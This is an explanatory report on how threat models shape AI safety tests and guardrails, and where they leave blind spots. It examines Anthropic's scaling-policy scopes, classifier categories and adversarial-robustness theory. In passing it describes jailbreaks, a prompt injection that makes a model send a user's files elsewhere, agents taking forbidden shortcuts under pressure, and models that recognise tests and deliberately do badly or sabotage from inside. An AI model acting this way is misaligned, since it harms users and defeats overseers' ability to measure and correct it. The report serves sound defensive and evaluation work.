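# Do AI Safety Evaluations and Guardrails Built for One Threat Model Leave Exploitable Blind Spots?

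## What a threat model is and how it shapes tests and guardrails

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with chemistry, biology and computer security, and some of that help could do great damage if misused. The companies that build these models therefore run safety evaluations, which test what harm a model could do or enable, or how well its safeguards hold. They also add guardrails, which are measures to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Both start from some idea of who might misuse the model and how. Security engineers write that idea down as a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, with what access and resources, by what means and to what end.

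The "who" in a threat model is often an amateur. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes companies' biosafety rules as converging on "non-expert uplift", which means how much more a non-expert can achieve with a model than with the tools already available. Starting with amateurs is sensible, but experts, criminal groups, governments, company insiders and perhaps the AI systems themselves could also do harm. A test built around one of them may miss a route to harm that another would take. A blind spot is a route that a test does not measure or a guardrail does not cover.

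### The four parts and what each one decides

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, says a threat model usually specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without these details, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute, because the defence's inventor can dismiss every successful attack as unfair, or trivially easy to refute, because a critic can imagine an attacker with unlimited power. For language models, it is convenient to divide a threat model into actor, access, means and goal.

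The actor determines who should play the attacker in a test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares two invented adversaries. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for months with little money and access to a university laboratory. This person already knows the science, so Zhang suggests that evaluators recruit postdoctoral researchers rather than second-year undergraduates, and test whether the model helps with planning rather than whether it can recite facts. The other is a gang of five hacking for quick money. They have better tools and more money than the researcher but know less about their targets, so it makes sense to test the model's knowledge over several sessions. A label such as "moderately capable actor" would fit both and hide these differences.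 The profiles are illustrations, and Zhang has run no experiment on them.

The level of access determines what testers can work with. A member of the public types into a chat window, while someone who has the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, can alter the model itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the strongest case, "white-box" access, in which the attacker sees all the model's parameters and internal states. Security researchers often grant attackers this much access so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the weakness of the tester. Company evaluators may also have more access than the public. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), they can work with versions that have had no safety training, whereas ordinary users have only monitored access.

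An attacker's means are their tools, money, time and technique. Zhang points out that whether evaluators should count one success in five tries, or one in a hundred, depends on how long the imagined attacker can keep trying and how much they can spend. He cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which larger computing budgets were associated with higher success rates on hacking tasks. A test with a small computing budget may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

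The goal determines which questions evaluators ask the model and what counts as failure, though the other parts of the threat model also affect this. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official who wants to know whether a model would let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure where they already work. Because these insiders can program and know the site, the test can largely skip help with scouting it from outside and focus on help with moving from one machine to another inside the network. The paper suggests a possible danger threshold, which is the ability to write code that does this without ordinary security software detecting it. A model whose malicious code was detected would pass. If the official were worried about outsiders, the test would also need to cover scouting.

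### Guardrails and the attackers they suit

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the guardrails that a hypothetical developer might put around an AI assistant. The table below lists the main ones. The last column is an inference from how each guardrail works, since designers rarely specify an attacker for each one.

| Guardrail | How it works | Attacker it suits best |
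|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline requests that could help someone cause harm | A user who asks fairly directly |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate models read each request and each reply, and block those they judge harmful | A user whose intent shows in the text of one exchange |
| Account monitoring | The developer logs suspicious requests, suspends or bans the account, and reports the worst cases to the authorities | A user who keeps coming back under one identity |
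| Access controls | Identity checks limit who can open an account, or open another after a ban | Someone who cannot easily buy, borrow or fake an identity |

Clymer and colleagues define their "novice" unusually precisely, as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who takes more than two weeks to make a serious attempt at misuse. A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, must have at least the means a novice would have. The developer uses the hours the red team spends per harmful answer to estimate how many novices would give up. The whole argument depends on the explicit premise that the assistant poses no risk of the kind in question except by helping novices along one specified path.

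A guardrail may fail even against the kind of attacker it was designed to stop. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, describes safeguards as often brittle, because a model that refuses a harmful request will frequently comply once someone rewords it or adds text around it, a trick known as a jailbreak. Some developers have since done better. In tests reported in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some defences were hardened while others fell quickly and cheaply, depending on the company and the subject.

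### One test and five changes to it

Suppose evaluators recruit people with no scientific training, give each of them one ordinary chat account and one conversation, and find that nobody comes away with usable help towards a weapon. The developer has learned that people with that little skill, access and patience did not get that help. Even this finding is limited, because a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

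With the same guardrails in place, an expert who typed the novice's questions would probably meet the same refusals, but an expert would ask different questions. Someone who knows the field needs no introduction to it and may want help with a single difficult step, in a request that looks like ordinary research. The novices in the test never sent such a request, so the result does not show whether the guardrails would block it or how useful the answer would be.

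When attackers use many accounts instead of one, the finding still holds for each conversation but not for all of them combined. Several people can each collect a harmless-looking piece, and a ban removes only one of the group's many accounts. Zhang warns that tests with a single person and a single session may understate what an organised group can do. Clymer and colleagues' partial remedy is to measure separately how long it takes to get round the identity checks after a ban and add that time to the red team's score. But that time applies to novices, and a group that already holds a stock of accounts needs much less.

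Theft of the model's weights undermines the test result more. A thief can run the model on private machines, without the developer's classifiers or account bans, and can train away its refusals. A test of the guarded chatbot is then almost useless for judging the threat. Tests of the unguarded model still help show what the thief has gained, but they are less reliable too. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can hope to stay ahead of attackers partly because only evaluators can retrain the model to bring out dangerous abilities. After a theft, the attacker can retrain it too, and a state may have more expertise than the evaluators.

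In the next variant, called prompt injection, the attacker has no account. Someone plants an instruction in a web page or document, and an innocent user asks the model to read it. The original test had a hostile user and harmless material, the reverse of this case. A model that reliably refuses weapons questions might still obey a hidden instruction to send the user's files elsewhere, and account monitoring would flag the victim's account.

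The last threat model has no human attacker. In *PropensityBench* (2025), the threat actor is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. The agent is competent and has no malicious intent, but it may take a forbidden shortcut when time or resources run short. The benchmark gives the agent simulated dangerous tools, applies that pressure and measures how often it takes such a shortcut. Tests in which novices ask for help with weapons show what a model provides on request, not what it does unprompted. Treating the model as a possible threat also casts doubt on the original result from those tests because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it.

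No formula exists for converting an attack success rate under one threat model into a rate under another, for example, from 1% for novices to a predicted 5% for experts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, cautions against comparing attack success rates across threat models at all, because the rates can measure different risks.

### Three kinds of blind spot

Some blind spots are declared exclusions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to name the threat actors they have considered, and explicitly excludes protection against model theft from its own guidance. NIST's draft leaves out accidents. According to a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic aims one tier of its protections at non-state adversaries. Declaring an exclusion is honest and lets others take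 up the excluded work, but it also shows adversaries where to look.

Other gaps exist because nobody noticed them. An AI agent combined with specialised biological software may be capable of things that neither shows when tested alone, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Separate teams could test each one carefully and still miss the danger of the combination. Another gap concerns the security risks of giving outside testers access to advanced models, which Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls "poorly mapped" (quoted in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*).

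The third kind of blind spot occurs when people wrongly believe that an existing test covers a threat. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that testing one fixed attack against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence and keep adapting. Barnett and Thiergart report an example from computer security. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common class of software flaw. When another project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The 5% result was therefore far below the model's limit. This kind of blind spot is probably the hardest to correct, because people have less reason to keep looking after a reassuring result.

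A gap that one person knows about can be a blind spot for another. A developer may exclude state hackers in a policy document, while a customer who sees only that the model "passed its safety tests" assumes the tests covered such attackers.

### When a blind spot is exploitable

Many blind spots do no harm. A blind spot is exploitable only if an attack route lies outside what the test measures or the guardrail covers, some adversary can find and use that route, and it gives that adversary more than existing tools do.

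*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes a similar sequence for judging any malicious use of AI: whether a system could serve the purpose at all; how well it does so, including its cost and any improvement on other methods; and whether people use it that way in practice. Observed use is the most direct evidence for the second condition, but people who misuse AI hide it, so an absence of known cases proves little.

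The third condition is the easiest to forget. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines its danger levels by what a model adds to existing tools, and NIST likewise limits its draft to additional risk. The Frontier Model Forum explains that uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who have, for instance, only internet search. But existing tools now include other companies' models, and FAR.AI's researchers warn that someone refused by one model could try another. If a competitor's less restrictive model will answer the same question, a gap in a strict model's guardrails matters less, but those guardrails also protect the public less.

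Attackers also tend to meet either the second or the third condition, but not both. A government has the staff to find almost any gap, but it may already employ people who know more than the chatbot. An amateur has the most to gain but is the least able to find a gap. Barnett and Thiergart expected that capable attackers would often find it easier to do the work themselves, unless a model exceeded human ability or made attacks possible on a much larger scale. So the same gap may be exploitable in one model and not in another.

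There are limits to how many kinds of attacker an organisation can test against. Gekker and colleagues consider it often unfeasible to define every threat model in advance, and recommend refining them as testing goes on. NIST adds that an organisation may lack the time, equipment or rare expertise to imitate a serious attacker, and that realistic imitation can itself be dangerous or unethical. The evidence therefore needs to show whether tests and guardrails built for a narrow threat model leave gaps that meet all three conditions and, if so, whether broader threat modelling can close those gaps within these limits.

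## Which attackers and harms the developers' own rules cover

Developers disclose some of their blind spots in published rules that name the attackers they plan for and those they leave out. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has had such rules since September 2023, in a voluntary framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining a rewrite of the policy, reports that it had some influence, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks within months and the principles behind these frameworks helping to inform early laws in California, New York and the European Union. Similar frameworks can still name different attackers, so Anthropic's competitors don't necessarily share its exclusions. But Anthropic explains its reasons in enough detail for outsiders to examine them, and other developers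 could use the same ones.

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of protections, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. In May 2025 the company applied the third level, ASL-3, for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two standards, which address different sets of attackers. The deployment standard concerns what people can get from the model by using it, and the security standard concerns theft of the model's weights.

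### Amateurs seeking weapons

The deployment standard is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its main new guardrail was a set of classifiers that screened inputs and outputs for a narrow range of harmful information. At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to some of the other weapon types. For chemical and nuclear weapons, Anthropic therefore relied on older protections, such as training the model to refuse.

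Anthropic also designed the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's guardrails on most harmful requests in a domain. It based this choice on talks with biosecurity specialists. Making such weapons takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, attempts often fail, and people frequently get stuck on one or more steps. Most of the help a model could give would therefore come through many exchanges over a long period. A jailbreak that unlocks a single answer or leaves the model much less capable would not help an amateur much.

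In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said that the deployment measures do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or harms unrelated to those four kinds of weapon. They also do not aim to keep people from extracting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin.

This threat model also determined what the classifiers were trained on. Anthropic's staff listed prohibited uses, acceptable uses close to the threat, and plainly acceptable uses, then generated artificial examples of each to train the classifiers. If a weapon was missing from the list of prohibited uses, the classifiers had no direct examples of it to learn from.

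Anthropic's testing uses the same threat model. Its bug bounty pays outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks, which the company checks with questions drawn from that threat model. Researchers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks through the bounty and other red-teaming, and Anthropic says it has remedies for them. But the bounty gives researchers little financial reason to look for a jailbreak that works on only one hard question, so even a long period without a successful claim would be little evidence about jailbreaks of that kind.

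### Thieves, spies and employees

The security standard covers more kinds of attacker and names them more explicitly. The table combines the report's list with the fuller wording of the policy in force at the time.

| Kind of attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| States | State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
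| Other outsiders | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources that can devise new attacks using undisclosed software flaws |
| Employees | Those with no access to the systems that process model weights | Those who have such access or can request it, and anyone whom a state has compromised |

Anthropic widened the exclusion for employees on May 14, 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into use. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote. The change matters more than that suggests, because the exclusion now covers the employees closest to the weights that the standard exists to protect. The footnote classes insiders as "sophisticated" or basic by their access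 rather than their skill, so even a careless employee counts as sophisticated if they can request access to the relevant systems.

These employees still face obstacles. Anthropic grants access to the weights only temporarily, and only to people who use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out and might be noticed. Both measures slow down any thief, but Anthropic does not claim they would be enough to stop the employees it excludes.

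Scope sometimes depends on who is behind an attack rather than how it works. Anthropic lists coercing employees among the attack routes it considered. A criminal gang that threatened a junior employee would be in scope, but a government that did the same would not.

### The case for a narrow scope

Anthropic excludes the strongest states and groups on the grounds that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. If this is true, the blind spot is not exploitable, because it fails the third condition, that the route must give an adversary more than existing tools do. However, Anthropic's policy states that further testing "should confirm" this, so it is a prediction that Anthropic would have to check again for each stronger model.

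Such checks have become harder. According to Anthropic, by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Those tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the studies finished. If testing cannot settle how much a model helps with biological weapons, it is a weak basis for assuming that a state would gain little.

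The argument also assumes that only the thief will use the model. A government with its own weapons scientists might learn little from a stolen model, but it could pass the weights on or lose control of them, and the next holder might learn a lot.

The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a different reason for employees. Anthropic's weapons scenarios involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it considers more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from a theft. It also reasons that few employees could steal the weights, so they do not change the overall risk much. Having few possible thieves does make theft less likely, but the second condition requires only one adversary who can find and use the route, and an employee with access to the weights is very well placed to do so. If that employee published the weights,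 many people could then use the model unguarded, as in Anthropic's scenarios. Anthropic may well be right that a jailbreak is the likelier route, which is a good reason to work on jailbreaks first, but a theft could still cause harm.

In the same change log entry, Anthropic argues that the danger from models that could automate AI research generally comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, and does not depend on anyone stealing weights. So part of the case for leaving out human insiders is that sabotage by the model itself is more worrying.

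Another reason for a narrow scope is that classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic considers some of these false positives inevitable but reports that it reduced them significantly between the research version and the released one. This reason does not bear on any of the three conditions. It explains why a developer might accept a gap, but it does not show that nobody can exploit the gap. It is a good reason not to block the formula for sarin, since doing so would inconvenience chemistry students and protect almost nobody. To justify leaving out the chemical weapons that the first classifiers did not cover, Anthropic would also need evidence that the model added little to existing tools, or that its other guardrails held.

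Anthropic reduces the drawbacks of strict blocking by exempting some customers. After checking that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the rules in the past, it can switch off certain classifiers for that organisation while continuing to monitor its use. This makes it easier to justify strict blocking for the general public. But it also makes the exempted accounts more attractive to attackers, and their safety depends on the vetting and monitoring.

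The last argument, that effort should go where the risk is greatest, is convincing when the attacker is an amateur who needs many answers. It is less so when the attacker is an expert stuck on one difficult step, who might need only a jailbreak that works on a single question. All three conditions could hold for such an expert: Anthropic excludes non-universal jailbreaks, the expert might find one, and the answer would be valuable if the model knew it. Outsiders cannot judge how likely this is, partly because Anthropic, to avoid encouraging attempts, withholds the details of the threats it prioritized.

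### Stronger attackers in the later policy

The policy has changed several times, and at least one change narrowed its coverage. In October 2024 Anthropic clarified which attackers the ASL-3 security standard covered. It also removed a commitment from the lower ASL-2 standard to protect against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic reasoned that models under ASL-2 were not yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter.

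Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds for dangerous ability or use. For each one, Anthropic gives its own plans and, separately, more ambitious recommendations for the industry.

| Threshold | Source of harm | Harm | Anthropic's own plan, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds | Catastrophic damage | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections |
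| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A well-resourced team | Damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI system itself | Sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, and on how Anthropic monitors them |
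| Automated research | Users, including teams backed by leading states; insiders; the AI itself | Catastrophic harm as research speeds up | Pursue ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of AI development and publish outside reviews |

Neither hacking nor radiological and nuclear weapons, which were part of the 2025 threshold, appear by name among the four.

The attacker in the second row is far more capable than the amateur of 2025. Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model meets the threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic adopted this description in May 2026, when it revised the threshold for new weapons to fit the threat better. In March 2025, it had added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced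 state programs" to develop weapons.

It is not clear that the protections have been raised to match this stronger attacker. Anthropic promises measures "at least as strong" as ASL-3, whose deployment standard was designed to guard against people with basic training. A stricter requirement, that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, appears only in the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic says it expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and misaligned AI anyway, but it does not say this about new weapons.

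Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the rewrite dropped this pledge. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

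The rewrite also changed Anthropic's reason for not promising full protection against states. In 2025 Anthropic had argued that states would gain little. In 2026 it cited a report by RAND, an American think tank, which judged that nobody could currently secure model weights against the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber powers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. This concedes more than the earlier reason, because if a company cannot keep a state out, the second condition for an exploitable gap is met. Whether there is such a gap then depends on how much the state would gain. Anthropic's fourth threshold implies that the gain could be large, since at that point Anthropic wants developers to show that even teams backed by leading states would not become significantly more dangerous.

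The fourth threshold also covers the insiders whom ASL-3 left out. Anthropic recommends controls on employees and contractors, including the chief executive, because staff may use internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public products. Its own plan includes logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic said that it had met this threshold. The relevant part of the definition is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research. The company based its decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a document with its newest model saying that this model did not meet the threshold,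 though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Outside reviewers may disagree with a developer about when its models crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. If a policy covers stronger attackers only after a model crosses a threshold, recognising the crossing late delays that coverage.

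The policy's treatment of the AI system itself as a threat has developed separately. Early versions set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought that such abilities, at the level first considered, required ASL-3. Anthropic now gives the threat from AI systems much more space. The first threat model in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report defends eight claims about this danger, including that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

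### Hacking rules based on activities

When Anthropic made its model Claude Fable 5 available again, it published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block. This list, by contrast, sorts requests by activity and names no particular attacker.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development | Block all requests |
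| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from false positives |

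Anthropic acknowledges that high-risk work is often legitimate. Security professionals break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses, and only their identity and authorisation distinguish them from criminals. The text of a request rarely proves either, so Anthropic blocks everyone until it has better ways to give access to people it can trust. This avoids a weakness of rules built around amateurs, because an expert who asks for a prohibited tool is supposed to be refused just as a beginner would be. The policy also hinders legitimate security work, especially since Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin.

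Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models can also find, so that defenders can repair them. The classifiers should block requests to find flaws that no other model can. This builds the third condition for an exploitable gap into the guardrail and makes the boundary depend on other companies' products. As those products improve, Anthropic can allow more requests without any change in Fable 5 itself, but if it overestimates what they can do, it will give attackers a capability they couldn't get elsewhere.

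These classifiers do not cover some activities, including fraud and scams, general financial and cryptocurrency crime, cheating in games, and automated bypassing of websites' bot checks. Anthropic explains that separate classifiers block some of these and that it does not consider others harmful, but its list does not separate the two groups. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list whether an excluded activity has a different guardrail or none.

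The boundary between two guardrails can also be a weak point. Phishing that delivers malware is prohibited, but deception with no malware or other link to hacking is out of scope. A real attack may involve both, so preventing it may depend on how well the separate classifiers work together, which the list does not cover.

### Written rules and actual practice

These documents don't prove that the companies follow them, but some evidence comes from the companies' own admissions. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques are more relevant to blind spots than the delay, because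 a patient attacker would use them.

A company's tests can also be narrower than the goal they serve. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). It explained that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate, including state-sponsored teams. In October it announced that an automated system had met the goal, based on a comparison with bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. The result is useful evidence about those classifiers, but weaker evidence about chemical weapons, which the comparison didn't cover, and about state-sponsored teams, which may be more capable than a few hundred bounty hunters.

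Outside reviewers can see more than the public can. Anthropic (2026) removes some details from its published safety roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. METR worked from a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential material from METR's published review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive says the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees (Amodei, 2026). The policy's required yearly outside review is more limited because it checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe.

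It can also be unclear which document counts. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal transparency requirements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. If Calvin is right, the framework leaves out the setting where, according to the main policy, a misaligned AI is likely to be most dangerous in the near term. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly safety steps Anthropic had taken, including very strict filtering of biology requests.

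The difference between rules and practice is easiest to see in security. In May 2025 Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. In November 2026 Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He described this as typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Mathur does not report how serious the issues were or whether any could have let a thief reach the model weights. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its protections. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

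## Why protection against one attack need not cover another

Leaving an attack out of scope would do little harm if guardrails built for other attacks also stopped it. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, target universal jailbreaks but may also block some narrower ones. There are several theoretical reasons not to rely on such overlap, though they do not show how large the problem is in practice.

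### Attackers who can choose between attacks

To measure how well a system resists attack, researchers define an attack set, which contains every change an attacker may make to an input. One set might contain every small change to the brightness of an image's pixels, and another every slight rotation. The error against a set is the share of inputs for which at least one change in the set makes the system fail. For a chatbot's guardrail, it could be the share of harmful requests that get through with at least one rewording of a given kind.

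An attacker who knows two kinds of attack can use whichever one works on a particular input. The relevant figure is then the error against the union of the two sets, meaning both sets pooled together. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider this a more natural measure for security than the average of the separate errors. If E₁ and E₂ are the errors against each set, the union error has simple bounds:

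max(E₁, E₂) ≤ union error ≤ E₁ + E₂

Suppose each of two attacks gets 10 out of 100 harmful requests past a guardrail. An attacker who knows both attacks gets 10 requests through if the two sets are identical, and 20 if they don't overlap. If the attacks succeed independently, the expected number is 19. The range widens with more attacks. If 20 attacks each work on 2% of requests, the share that gets through with at least one attack could be anything from 2% to 40%. Testers therefore need to record which requests each attack got through, in addition to publishing a separate percentage for each attack.

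Tramèr and Boneh trained a model to recognize handwritten digits despite small pixel changes and slight rotations or shifts. Its error rates under the two attacks were 10.4% and 14.4%, so its union error, the share of images it got wrong under at least one attack, had to be between 14.4% and 24.8%. The union error was 16.2%, near the bottom of that range, because mostly the same images failed under both attacks.

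Even a developer who tests two attacks separately and correctly calculates the union error can underestimate an attacker who combines them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker rotation with weaker pixel changes, the same model's error rose from 16.2% to 37.4%.

### When two defences conflict

Adding a defence for each attack may not work either, because what helps against one attack can hurt against another. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in one simple task, no system can resist two particular attacks at once. The system must guess a hidden label, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, from two kinds of clue:

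- A single strong clue is itself +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, say 95% of the time.
- Many weak clues are numbers that tend to be slightly above zero if the label is +1 and slightly below zero if it is −1. Each is nearly useless alone, but together they can be informative.

One attacker can change every clue by a tiny amount, which barely affects the strong clue but makes the weak clues look as they would under the opposite label. Another attacker is limited to a fixed total amount of change and uses all of it to reverse the strong clue.

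Suppose the label is +1 and an attacker has shifted the weak clues. The strong clue still suggests +1, but the weak clues suggest −1. The clues look statistically identical when the label is −1 and an attacker has reversed the strong clue instead. The correct answers are opposite, so no single answer is right in both cases.

The system's accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to 100%. If it relies on the strong clue, it is right 95% of the time when an attacker shifts the weak clues and 5% of the time when an attacker reverses the strong one. Stronger attacks within the same limits can only lower the total, so the average error is at least 50%, no better than always answering +1. The union error is at least as high as the average.

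This result depends on the narrow assumptions that each attacker has just enough power to disguise one kind of clue completely and that the system has no other information. Tramèr and Boneh point out that such data are much simpler than real data, so the proof does not make failure inevitable in practice. The proof also concerns small numerical changes, not changes in wording.

Another assumption is that attackers disguise examples with either label. This matters especially for guardrails, because people disguise harmful requests as harmless ones but rarely do the reverse. If attackers disguised only harmful requests, a filter could block any request for which either kind of clue looked harmful. With informative enough clues, it would catch most requests disguised by either attack. But it would also block at least 5% of harmless requests, because the strong clue is misleading that often.

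The conflict was milder in experiments on real images than in the theorem. On the digits, a model trained against pixel changes had an error of 8.6%, and a separate model trained against rotations had an error of 5.4%. Without any conflict, a single model could in principle have reached a union error of 8.6%, but Tramèr and Boneh's best model had 16.2%. In most of their experiments, resisting several attacks added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against one attack.

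They also found a case in which training gave false reassurance. Many attacks calculate which small change would most increase a model's error. One model, trained only to resist small changes to each pixel, had 78% accuracy against a different kind of pixel attack that used this calculation, but 14% against an attack that did not. The training had made the calculation uninformative without removing the weakness, so a tester who ran only the usual attack would have wrongly concluded that protection had carried over.

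### Attackers who change route

A guardrail can also work exactly as intended and still prevent less harm than its test results suggest, because attackers may stop using the route it protects. Take an invented example in which 100 attackers all use route A, which succeeds 40% of the time. Route B succeeds 30% of the time, so nobody uses it. A new guardrail cuts the success rate of route A to 4% and does nothing to route B. If a share *s* of the attackers switch to route B, the expected number of successes is:

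4(1 − *s*) + 30*s* = 4 + 26*s*

| Share who switch | Successful attackers | True fall from 40 | Fall reported by a test of route A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 10.5 | 74% | 90% |
| 50% | 17 | 57.5% | 90% |
| All | 30 | 25% | 90% |

The test is accurate about route A in every row. The error would lie in treating its result as the fall in successful attacks.

Switching routes usually takes an attacker time, money or new skills. Suppose a success is worth $10,000 to each attacker, and moving from route A to route B raises the chance of success by 26 percentage points. Attackers would then switch only if it cost them less than $2,600. If their costs were spread evenly between zero and $5,200, half of them would switch and 17 would succeed.

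The guardrail prevents 36 − 26*s* successful attacks, where *s* is the share of attackers who switch, so it always prevents at least 10. It is worthwhile if those attacks would do more harm than the guardrail itself, counting its expense and false positives. A guardrail that does as much harm as five successful attacks is worthwhile however many attackers switch, but one that does as much harm as 20 is worthwhile only if fewer than about 62% switch.

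These calculations assume that a successful attack does equal harm by either route. If a successful attack by route B did twice as much harm as one by route A, the guardrail would increase total harm once more than about 64% of attackers switched to route B.

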